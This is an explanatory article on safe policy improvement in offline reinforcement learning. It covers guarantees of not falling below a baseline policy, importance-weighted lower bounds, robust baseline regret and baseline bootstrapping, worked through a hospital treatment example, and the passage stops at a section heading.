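# Safe policy improvement: guarantees of doing no worse than a baseline, and what they cost in capability

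## What a safe policy improvement guarantee promises

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The methods compute a new decision rule from a record of past decisions and their outcomes, and guarantee, with a probability the user chooses, that the new rule will do no worse on average than the one already in use. They are of interest where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give the example of gas turbine control, where it is safer to learn from the logs of a conventional controller than to let an algorithm experiment on the turbine. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that in crop management and clinical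 tests the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad update can stay in use for a long time.

This section's running example is also medical. It comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that set out much of the problem in its present form. Doctors treat a sometimes fatal disease according to some existing rule, and an analyst uses records of past cases to propose a different one. Thomas would call the new rule safe to deploy only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as the current one.

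### States, actions and returns

Suppose each patient comes in once a month. The *state* is everything the doctor knows that bears on the decision, such as symptoms, test results and earlier drugs. The *action* is the treatment. The patient then moves, partly by chance, to a new state. Each month also has a numerical *reward*, say 1 if the patient has no relapse and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever part of the patient's history matters.

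The *return* is the total reward over time. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a good month a year from now counts a little over half as much as a good month today, and a patient who never relapses has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Because outcomes depend partly on luck, we compare policies by their *expected return*, the average return over all possible outcomes. The expected return of a policy π is usually written J(π). If the doctors' current rule gives every patient a 70% chance of a good month, its expected return is 0.7 × 20 = 14.

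*Offline data* are a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards, with no chance to try anything new. The *baseline policy* is the existing rule that the new one must not fall below, and it is normally also the rule that produced the record. Methods require different information about the baseline. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the rule itself, including its action probabilities. Thomas's algorithms require the action probabilities of whichever rule produced each recorded case, plus a numerical performance level to beat. Doctors rarely write their rule down as a table of probabilities, but Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a guarantee is still possible when the analyst has to estimate the baseline from the same data.

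### The formal guarantee

In symbols, the promise is

Pr[ J(π_new) ≥ J(π_base) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ (delta) is the permitted chance that the procedure returns a policy that breaks the promise. The slack ζ (zeta) is how far below the baseline a policy may fall without breaking it, which Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) call the "admissible performance loss" in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 1, the hospital whose doctors achieve 14 is guaranteed at least 13 at the 95% level. The guarantee therefore doesn't require improvement, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) state explicitly in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A slack of 20, the whole range of possible returns in this example, would exclude no policy.

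In Thomas's version of the guarantee, the environment is fixed and the 95% is a probability over possible sets of data. Suppose the hospital could collect its files over and over, each time with new patients from the same population and doctors who follow the same rule, and ran the procedure on every set of files. The procedure would return a policy that breaks the promise in at most 5% of those runs. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the files are fixed and the unknown environment has a probability distribution given those files. The promise has to hold across 95% of that distribution.

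Thomas's guarantee applies to the procedure over many runs, so it is wrong to conclude that a policy it has returned is good with 95% confidence. Thomas gives a counterexample, a procedure that answers "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and returns some policy the other 5%. If the required performance is higher than any policy could achieve, every policy the procedure returns is bad. The guarantee still holds, because the procedure returns a bad policy no more than 5% of the time. A Bayesian guarantee does apply to the particular policy returned, but only for someone who accepts the prior beliefs that went into it.

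### Doing nothing keeps the promise

An algorithm can easily satisfy the formula by outputting the baseline unchanged. The two returns are then equal in any environment and with any data, so the guarantee holds even with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. Simão says that an algorithm that always does this counts as safe. Thomas makes the same point about an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found", and says that constructing a safe algorithm is, by itself, neither challenging nor particularly interesting. Thomas dropped the method's original name, "high confidence policy improvement", because it wrongly suggested that the method would produce an improvement.

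*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduces conservative policy iteration, an algorithm with a stronger guarantee. With high probability, each update improves the policy, and updates continue until the policy is close to the best the algorithm's search procedure can find. But the algorithm has to interact with the environment and restart it from states the designer chooses, which a hospital with only past records cannot do.

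Non-degradation alone is therefore free, and what separates a good method from a useless one is how much gain it delivers while it keeps the promise. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- The *permitted loss* is the slack ζ, the amount by which the new policy may fall short without breaking the promise.
- The *certified gain* is the improvement over the baseline that the certificate itself guarantees.
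- The *realised gain* is the improvement that actually occurs, J(π_new) − J(π_base), which nobody can read off the data exactly.

If the hospital's new rule achieves 16, the realised gain is 2. The certificate guaranteed only that the rule would achieve at least 13, so it permitted a loss of 1 and certified no gain. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use ζ for a guaranteed gain, whereas here it means the permitted loss.

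Petrik and colleagues also give a small example in which certified and realised gain differ. The data are consistent with two environments, X and Y. Change A to the baseline gains 1 point in X and nothing in Y, and change B gains nothing in X and 1 point in Y. Neither change alone has any certified gain, though either might realise a full point. A policy that tosses a coin between A and B gains half a point in both environments, so its certified gain is half a point, but it gives up the chance of the full point.

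Experiments should report these things separately, and some do. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports the average gain in value, the "mistake rate" (how often the method returns something worse than the baseline) and the "improvement rate" (how often it returns something strictly better). Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method kept the mistake rate at or below the 5% target. A method that always returns the baseline would have a mistake rate of zero, but its average gain and improvement rate would also be zero.

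### Why optimising on the record can backfire

Laroche and colleagues use the term "Basic RL" for computing the policy that looks best on the data, without a safety guarantee. Basic RL estimates each transition probability by counting, such as the fraction of times that one state followed when the doctors gave a particular drug in another. It then treats the estimates as the truth and solves for the optimal policy.

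The trouble comes from actions that rarely appear in the records. Suppose the usual drug gave a good month in 700 cases out of 1,000, and a rare drug went to two patients, who both did well. The rare drug's estimated success rate is then 100%, so the optimiser prescribes it to everyone. If its true rate is 50%, two good results would happen by luck one time in four, and with ten such drugs, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is about 94%. The optimiser picks the drug whose estimate is most inflated. The hospital's expected return falls from 14 to 10, while the model built from the records predicts 20.

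The problem is worse when decisions come in sequence. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the estimated value of a state includes the estimated values of the states that follow, so an inflated estimate in one state spreads to others. Treatments that lead towards the state with the miracle drug start to look good too. Kakade and Langford quote a bound on the resulting loss. If the value estimates are off by at most ε, a policy that acts greedily on them can fall below the old one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 38 times ε when γ = 0.95.

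Plain optimisation is provably near-optimal when the data contain every action in every state often enough. But Simão reports, from the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, that even on small tasks the data almost always lack at least one combination of state and action, and warns that the resulting policies may "perform terribly in the real environment". Scholl and colleagues found that an older algorithm, meant to take uncertainty into account, sometimes chose actions that appeared nowhere in the data. When they forbade such actions wherever they could, performance improved strongly.

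### Coverage and the performance difference lemma

The data in these cases lacked *coverage*, which is how well a dataset represents the states a particular policy would reach and the actions it would take there. The hospital's files cover the doctors' own rule very well, since that rule generated them, but may cover a rival rule badly or not at all. If the doctors always prescribe drug A in some state, the files contain no evidence about drug B in that state, and records from ten times as many patients would add none. Simão shows that an algorithm can still make up for some missing coverage if it knows how the problem is structured. For instance, if it knows that a drug acts the same way in two similar states, it can use evidence from one state in the other.

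A short piece of mathematics shows why coverage matters so much. Define the *advantage* A_base(s, a) as the amount by which it is better, starting in state s, to take action a once and then return to the baseline than to follow the baseline throughout. It can be negative. The performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford's paper, is the identity

J(π_new) − J(π_base) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_base(s, a) ],

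where the states s come from the discounted distribution of states that the *new* policy visits, and the actions a are the ones it chooses there. In one line: the total gain is the sum of the small gains and losses at each decision, in the situations that the new policy leads to. If the average advantage is 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the gain is 2.

The proof in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) handles one decision at a time. At the first visit, the new policy's action contributes its advantage over the baseline to the difference in value between the two policies. The rest of the difference is the same comparison one month later, from whatever state the patient is then in, discounted by γ. Repeating this step indefinitely shows that the whole difference is the sum of the discounted advantages. The proof does not require the two policies to be similar.

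The files contain the states that the baseline visits, but applying the lemma requires the states that the new policy will visit. A rule can look better at nearly every decision on record and still do worse if it steers patients into conditions that the doctors seldom saw and then handles them badly. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch and quantify it as the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time that an optimal policy spends in a state and the share that the current policy spends there. If a state takes up 20% of the time under the optimal policy and 0.1% under the current one, the largest ratio is at least 200. Their bound on the distance to the optimum grows in proportion to this ratio, which is an early form of the coverage conditions in later work.

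Methods differ largely in how they handle sparse data. Some weight the recorded cases by how much more likely the new policy was to produce them (importance weights), some copy the baseline wherever the data are too sparse (baseline bootstrapping), and some judge a policy by its worst plausible advantage over the baseline (relative pessimism).

### What lies outside the guarantee

"Safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning. It can refer to exploration that avoids catastrophes during learning, to hard constraints on what a system may do, to aversion to risky outcomes, or to whether people can interrupt the system. Safe policy improvement deals with one source of danger, ignorance of the environment due to limited data, and with one kind of harm, an expected return below the baseline's. (It has no connection with "safe Pareto improvements", a concept in game theory.)

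The guarantee covers expected return, which is an average, so it does not extend to any individual case. A new treatment rule could help nine patients in ten, kill some of the rest, and still satisfy the guarantee. Simão notes that the usual criterion ignores both the spread of returns and the worst returns, so a designer who cares about those has to optimise a different criterion.

The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out. In the example, the reward counts relapses, so a drug that prevents relapses but ruins the kidneys would count as an improvement unless the kidney damage also raised the relapse rate. Thomas quotes Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine gives people what they ask for, not what they should have asked for. In 2015, Thomas knew of no specific remedy in the literature beyond revising the reward by trial and error. The proofs also assume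 that the world doesn't change between when the data are collected and when the policy is used. Thomas writes that if bacteria have since become resistant to an antibiotic, the old records will make the drug look better than it is.

The baseline may also be bad. Galesloot and colleagues object that methods which fall back on the baseline assume it is safe, and that the guarantee doesn't ensure any minimum level of safety. If the doctors' rule leads to a fatal overdose in 2% of cases, a new rule with the same overdose rate can still satisfy the guarantee. They propose a *shield*, a filter that removes any action whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state, given the data, is too high. To use a shield, someone has to tell the algorithm which states are unsafe and which transitions between states are possible.

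## Testing a candidate policy on held-out data

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) fix a candidate policy learned from records, then test it on fresh data. The user sets the failure probability δ and the performance level to beat, which is usually an estimate of the baseline's expected return.

### One candidate, one test

The data are *trajectories*. Each one is the complete record of one patient's states, actions and rewards, labelled with the policy that produced it. The algorithm has four steps:

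1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate. For each policy it considers, the algorithm predicts the lower confidence bound that the test set would give. Among the policies that it expects to pass, it takes the one with the highest estimated return. If it expects none to pass, it takes the one with the highest predicted bound.
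3. Using only the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the hospital keeps its present rule.

The guarantee depends only on step 3, so step 2 can use any learning algorithm to search for candidates. A bad search produces candidates that fail, which wastes data but doesn't break the guarantee. Researchers have since applied this design to language models, under the name Seldonian algorithms.

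With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by searching only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. If the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, an even mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets the proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training set and scoring the result on the rest.

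Why allow only one candidate? Suppose the hospital had two, both in truth slightly worse than the doctors' rule, and adopted whichever one passed. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the hospital makes a mistake if either does, so its error rate can reach 10%. With 20 such candidates and independent errors it would be 64%. A search through policy space may try thousands, which is why the algorithm keeps the test set out of the search. (Repeated runs add up in the same way. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the paper's bound on the chance of any bad policy in k rounds from 2δ to kδ.)

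### Weighting the recorded cases

Step 3 has to estimate how the candidate would perform from trajectories that a different policy produced. It does so with the *importance-weighted return*:

X = R × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_base(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_base(a_T|s_T)]

Here R is the return of the recorded trajectory, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and T is the number of decisions. If the doctors gave drug A half the time and the candidate always gives it, that decision doubles the weight of a patient who got drug A and gives zero weight to a patient who got drug B. The chance that a given treatment makes a patient better or worse is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio and the method needs no model of the disease.

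The average of X over many trajectories is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that the estimate is too low on average if the baseline never takes some of those actions. A lower bound on the expected return therefore stays valid.

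Weighted returns can become very large because the ratios for each decision are multiplied together. The paper's example is mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 20 decisions per trajectory, a single weighted return could in principle exceed a billion, although no real return exceeds 1. In 100,000 recorded trajectories, the largest weighted return was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Any lower bound has to allow for the possibility that the sample is missing a few enormous values or includes one by luck.

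### Three lower bounds

One option is a *concentration inequality*, a theorem that limits how far an average can stray from the true mean without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. The best-known one, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value. On the mountain-car data it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues therefore derived their own inequality, which caps every weighted return at a threshold c:

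lower bound = average of min(X, c) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V·ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories and V is the sample variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. A high cap inflates the second term, and a low cap throws away real return. The algorithm chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, because the theorem requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data in the bound. On the same mountain-car trajectories this inequality gave 0.154.

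The other two options make assumptions that are usually false but often close to true. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinitely many trajectories. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap resamples the recorded values 2,000 times to estimate how much their average varies, and corrects for bias and skew. (It is unrelated to baseline bootstrapping.) Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either of these "semi-safe". They argue that all three bounds also assume an unchanging environment, which may be further from the truth than normality. They also note that medical researchers commonly rely on BCa.

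They checked the error rates on a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed a 95% lower bound 100,000 times and counted how often it exceeded the true mean, which is permitted 5% of the time. The concentration inequality's bound never did. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed around 5% throughout. In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the check with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that BCa's error rate was slightly above the permitted 5%. I would not read much more into these figures, since a product of 20 ratios can have a far heavier tail than a gamma distribution.

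### Gridworld, mountain car and advertising

Thomas and colleagues then ran the whole algorithm with δ = 0.05 and the baseline's estimated performance as the level to beat. On mountain car with the concentration inequality, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, it found an optimal policy under all three bounds.

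They also tested an incremental version, which deploys each policy that passes and uses it to collect new data. With BCa, this version could guarantee improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. It wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car, and made no errors in the other two studies, a 4 × 4 gridworld and an advertising problem. These error rates are only empirical, because the proof doesn't cover the way the incremental version reuses its test data. Even so, it was much more practical than Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, which would have needed more gridworld trajectories for a single policy change than the whole experiment used.

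A test on held-out data can certify only a small part of a policy's actual gain. In their off-policy evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues simulated advertising on a large company's website, using its records, with 20 choices per visitor between two classes of advertisement. The baseline averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, so the certified gain was about a twentieth of the actual gain. They concede that such a small guaranteed improvement may not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803, which certified about 40% of the actual gain. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day and could collect that much data in weeks, but few hospitals could.

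### How the cost grows with the horizon

A worked example shows where all these data go. Suppose a course of treatment has ten decisions between two drugs, and the return is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The records come from a policy that tosses a fair coin at every decision, and its recovery rate is known to be 50%. The candidate always prescribes one particular drug in each state, and its true recovery rate is 55%. The analyst accepts a 5% chance of approving a policy that is no better, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real gain. This second probability is the test's *power*. If the averages are roughly normal, the required number of observations is

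n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance / 0.05² ≈ 2,470 × variance.

If the hospital can simply try the candidate on patients, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25, and about 600 patients are enough.

If the hospital has only records of treatments chosen by coin flip, an average of one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trajectories matches all ten of the candidate's choices. A patient whose treatment matches and who recovers has a weighted return of 1,024, and everyone else has 0. The variance is now 1,024 × 0.55 − 0.55² ≈ 563, and the test needs about 1.4 million trajectories. Since a fifth of the data goes to the search, the hospital needs about 1.7 million in all. Replacing the normal approximation with the concentration inequality raises the test set to about 3.2 million trajectories, a little over twice as many. The mismatch between the two policies has a much larger effect, increasing the number needed by a factor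 of more than two thousand.

| Decisions per trajectory | Largest weight | Recorded trajectories for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 32 | about 43,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.4 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.4 billion |

In the longer problems, each additional decision doubles the amount of data required. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls the amount of data needed for tight importance-sampling bounds prohibitive in robotics, where data are scarce.

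Testing a candidate takes much less data when it is closer to the baseline. If the deterministic candidate is mixed with the coin so that the mixture picks the preferred drug 60% of the time, the largest weight falls from 1,024 to about 6. If the gain shrinks in proportion, from 0.05 to 0.01, and the weights are unrelated to recovery, about 31,000 trajectories are enough to detect it. The hospital would then get a fifth of the improvement with about 2% of the data needed to test the deterministic candidate.

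### Remedies and their price

An easy way to reduce the data needed is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which is called *weighted importance sampling*. In the example, this estimate is the recovery rate among the patients whose treatment matched, and it cuts the requirement from 1.4 million to about 630,000. But the estimate is biased in general, so, as Thomas explains, the exact inequalities no longer apply and the certificate becomes approximate.

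*Doubly robust* estimates start from a model's prediction of the outcome and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model is accurate, the corrections are small and so is the variance. In the example, a model that predicts a 55% chance of recovery for everyone also brings the requirement down to about 630,000. A more detailed model would help if recovery depended on the model's inputs. But no model can predict the random variation in recovery, and the weights still multiply that variation by up to 1,024.

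*Clipping* caps the weights. With non-negative rewards, this can only bias the estimate downward, so the certificate stays sound. In the example, though, clipping at 100 lowers the candidate's expected score from 0.55 to about 0.05, so the test cannot certify that the candidate beats 0.50, however much data there is. Clipping works when huge weights are rare accidents, but it fails here because all of the evidence in the candidate's favour carries a huge weight.

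### Optimising the certified gain without a split

The data are split because a policy chosen for looking good on some data can't be tested fairly on the same data. A bound that holds for every policy at once would make the split unnecessary. For a finite list of candidates, the analyst can get such a bound by dividing δ among them before seeing the data. A candidate with share p gets an error allowance of pδ, and its margin grows with ln(1/(pδ)) = ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ). *PAC-Bayesian* bounds ("probably approximately correct") do the same for infinite families of policies. The analyst fixes a distribution P over decision rules in advance, usually the one that reproduces the baseline. A new policy corresponds to another distribution Q, and ln(1/p) is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P and is therefore small for policies near the baseline.

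In *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) use such a bound as the learning objective. Their algorithm searches for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement, using all the data for both the search and the guarantee. If that improvement is positive, the user deploys the policy, and otherwise keeps the baseline and collects more data with it. They tested this on four image and video datasets, which they converted into logs where a baseline picks a label and the only feedback is whether it was right. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly deterministic. An older PAC-Bayesian bound never guaranteed an improvement. One of the new bounds guaranteed an improvement in most settings, and another, which includes a simple form of the doubly robust correction, did so in all of them.

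*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) tightened the bounds further with a gentler form of clipping. For non-negative rewards, the method replaces each weighted reward X with (1/λ)·ln(1 + λX). With λ = 0.01, 1 becomes 0.995 and 1,024 becomes about 242. For a single policy, the average of the smoothed values minus ln(1/δ)/(λn) is a valid lower bound.

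The selection experiment by Sakhi and colleagues is the clearest illustration I know of the benefit of a tighter bound. Each of 110 runs offered a choice of four policies: a poor baseline, a near-ideal policy and two that an algorithm had learned from logged data. The table sums their results across 11 datasets.

| How the policy was selected | Worse than the baseline | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|
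| Plain importance-weighted estimate | 11 | 75 |
| Self-normalised (weighted) estimate | 10 | 85 |
| Efron–Stein bound on the self-normalised estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound with clipped weights | 0 | 10 |
| Implicit-exploration bound | 0 | 80 |
| Logarithmic-smoothing bound | 0 | 86 |

Selecting by a point estimate led to a policy worse than the baseline in about one run in ten. Selecting by any of the four bounds never did, so the error column doesn't distinguish them, but one bound never found the best policy and another found it 86 times. The task was easier than most real ones because it included a near-ideal candidate.

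When Sakhi and colleagues used the bound to learn policies from scratch in 200 scenarios, the certified gain averaged 26.3% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect policy, and the realised gain averaged 36.8%. The certified gain was therefore about seven-tenths of the realised gain, compared with a twentieth in the advertising study with 2 million trajectories. The comparison favours the newer method because its problems have only one decision each, so the weights are never multiplied together. Sakhi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work.

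Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 refines the same recipe of an estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty:

- *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) selects the policy with the highest estimated value after subtracting a multiple of its standard error.
- *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines truncated weights with a variance penalty, so that updates are cautious where coverage is poor and bold where it is good.
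- *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) derives a two-sided PAC-Bayesian bound for another way of smoothing the weights, and notes that logarithmic smoothing gives tighter guarantees still.
- *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the error in the whole distribution of outcomes. An analyst can then compare policies by a measure of risk instead of the average.

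*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) studies systems that retrain on all their past data after each deployment. Its bound holds for every round simultaneously. The paper also finds that the earlier method's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even when the baseline is already optimal. A modified estimator converges faster under mild conditions. This work is an advance for recommender systems and advertising, but it too covers only one decision at a time.

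### False acceptance against missed improvements

Such a test can accept a policy that is worse than the baseline or reject one that is better, and the guarantee limits only the first error, through δ. In the ten-decision example, an analyst with 100,000 trajectories instead of 1.4 million still has a 5% false-acceptance rate, but the power drops from 80% to about 16%. About five out of six improvements of this size would then end in "no solution found". The smallest gain that the test would detect 80% of the time, its *minimum detectable gain*, rises to about 0.21, which means the candidate would have to cure 71% of patients.

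The analyst can gain some power by raising δ, the allowed false-acceptance rate. Reaching 80% power takes about 640,000 trajectories at δ = 20% and about 2.3 million at δ = 1%. The horizon has a much larger effect on the number of trajectories needed, so for long-horizon problems it usually makes more sense to propose a less ambitious candidate than to accept more errors.

Low power also makes passing the test less informative. Suppose half of all candidates have the 55% recovery rate and the other half are exactly as good as the baseline. About 6% of accepted policies are then no better than the baseline if the test uses 1.4 million trajectories, and about 23% if it uses 100,000, even though δ is 5% in both cases.

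Even the baseline would usually fail this test if it were the candidate. To pass, the 95% lower bound on its expected return would have to exceed that expected return, which happens at most 5% of the time if the bound is valid.

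## Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Petrik and colleagues explain why even the baseline can fail a test of this kind. Suppose an analyst treats every environment that the data do not rule out as plausible. An all-or-nothing test accepts the new policy only if its return in its worst plausible environment is at least the baseline's return in the baseline's best one. But both policies would run in the same environment, and conditions that lower one policy's return often lower the other's too.

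Their example has two decisions. At the first, the analyst knows that a new action earns 1 point more than the baseline's action. Both policies then reach a state where they act alike, and the analyst can't tell from the data whether the result there is +10 or −10. The new policy's return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy, although it is 1 point better in either case. The baseline would also fail if tested against itself, because the test would compare −10 with 10.

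### One environment for both policies

Petrik and colleagues propose to compare the policies within each plausible environment M and look for the largest guaranteed difference:

maximise over π: the minimum over plausible M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_base) ]

They call this minimising *robust baseline regret*. The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the plausible set contains the true environment, the policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline by at least its score.

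For each state and action, the set contains all transition probabilities within a distance e(s, a) of the recorded frequencies. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that state and action. The best policy can therefore change the treatment in well-documented states and follow the doctors in the others.

In their example with changes A and B, where only a coin toss between the two had a certified gain, the returns are as follows:

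| Policy | Return in X | Return in Y | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Change B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In a known environment, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Here no deterministic policy guarantees an improvement over the baseline, and Petrik and colleagues prove that no constant factor bounds the loss from considering only deterministic policies. Maximising the worst-case return would not help either. It selects change B, whose return of 2 only equals the baseline's best, so Petrik and colleagues' all-or-nothing algorithm would keep the baseline because it requires a strict improvement.

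However, Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the environment where a given new policy does worst relative to the baseline is NP-hard. For one policy alone, a computer can efficiently find the most harmful transitions one state at a time. When two policies are compared, a transition that harms the new one may also harm the baseline, so the choices in different states interact. The proof uses this interaction to encode logic puzzles, representing each true-or-false variable as a transition that can go one of two ways.

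The problem becomes easy if the analyst knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and the analyst only has to compute the new policy's worst case. Petrik and colleagues assume this knowledge in their practical algorithm because the baseline generated most of the data. In a 36-state simulation of website customers, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, while the policy that looked best in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that many baselines take every action some of the time, in which case the assumption removes all the uncertainty and the algorithm becomes plain optimisation.

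### Penalising rare actions

Petrik and colleagues also describe a cheaper approximation, the *reward-adjusted MDP* or RaMDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process). It keeps the estimated transition probabilities and lowers the rewards:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − γR_max/(1 − γ) × e(s, a)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward. The penalty covers the worst that an error of size e could do, which is to send a patient to the worst possible future instead of the best. Petrik and colleagues prove that if the error bounds hold, a policy's return under the adjusted rewards is never higher than its true return. The algorithm finds the best policy under these rewards and deploys it only if its adjusted return beats the baseline's best plausible return. This test is also all-or-nothing, and it is stricter than the previous one.

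Laroche and colleagues calculated the penalty needed for the guarantee in a small gridworld where the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, and got about 100/√n. An action with 10,000 records would still carry a penalty of 1, as much as the goal is worth. The safety test failed every time, so they dropped it and tuned the penalty by trial and error. The value that worked was 0.003/√n, more than 30,000 times smaller. At 0.004/√n the policies avoided the goal because there were few data near it, and at 0.002/√n they behaved much like plain optimisation. The RaMDP in their experiments is therefore a heuristic without a guarantee.

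### Copying the baseline, action by action

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues, gives up on finding the largest guaranteed gain. In return it is about as fast as plain optimisation. It has four steps:

1. Count how many times each action appears in each state.
2. Mark as uncertain every pair of state and action with fewer than N records.
3. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the data, as plain optimisation does.
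4. Find the policy with the highest return in this estimated model, among those that take every marked action exactly as often as the baseline does.

Step 4 starts from the baseline and repeats two operations. It computes the estimated value Q(s, a) of each action under the current policy, and then updates the policy in every state:

- a marked action keeps its baseline probability;
- the unmarked action with the highest Q gets all the remaining probability;
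- every other unmarked action gets zero.

Laroche and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the best allowed policy in the estimated model.

Suppose one state in the hospital has three drugs, and the threshold is N = 10. A drug's value is the patient's chance of a good month, and the estimates for drugs A and B are correct.

| Drug | Doctors' probability | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability | Plain optimisation |
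|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 |

Drug C looks best, but only four patients have had it. Suppose its true value is 0.2. The doctors' rule then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.53. SPIBB scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, and plain optimisation, which gives everyone drug C, scores 0.20.

Now suppose drug C really is worth 0.95. The doctors score 0.605, SPIBB scores 0.725 and plain optimisation scores 0.95, so SPIBB's caution lowers its score by 0.225.

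SPIBB's gain over the doctors is 0.12 in both cases. Both policies give drug C to a tenth of patients, so its unknown value adds the same amount to each score and cancels out of the difference. Petrik and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they compare policies within a single environment, but SPIBB doesn't require a search for a worst case.

SPIBB could change how often it prescribes drug C if the hospital collected six more records of it, which would take about 60 more patients at the doctors' usual rate. But if the doctors never prescribe a drug, its baseline probability is zero and its count stays at zero, so SPIBB will never prescribe it. For the same reason, SPIBB can't change a baseline that always takes the same action in each state.

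The threshold also makes the policy change abruptly. With nine records, drug C keeps its probability of 0.1. If the estimate is still 0.95 after the tenth record, the probability rises to 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with an error budget for each state, which allows small changes to the probabilities of uncertain actions.

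### The guarantee

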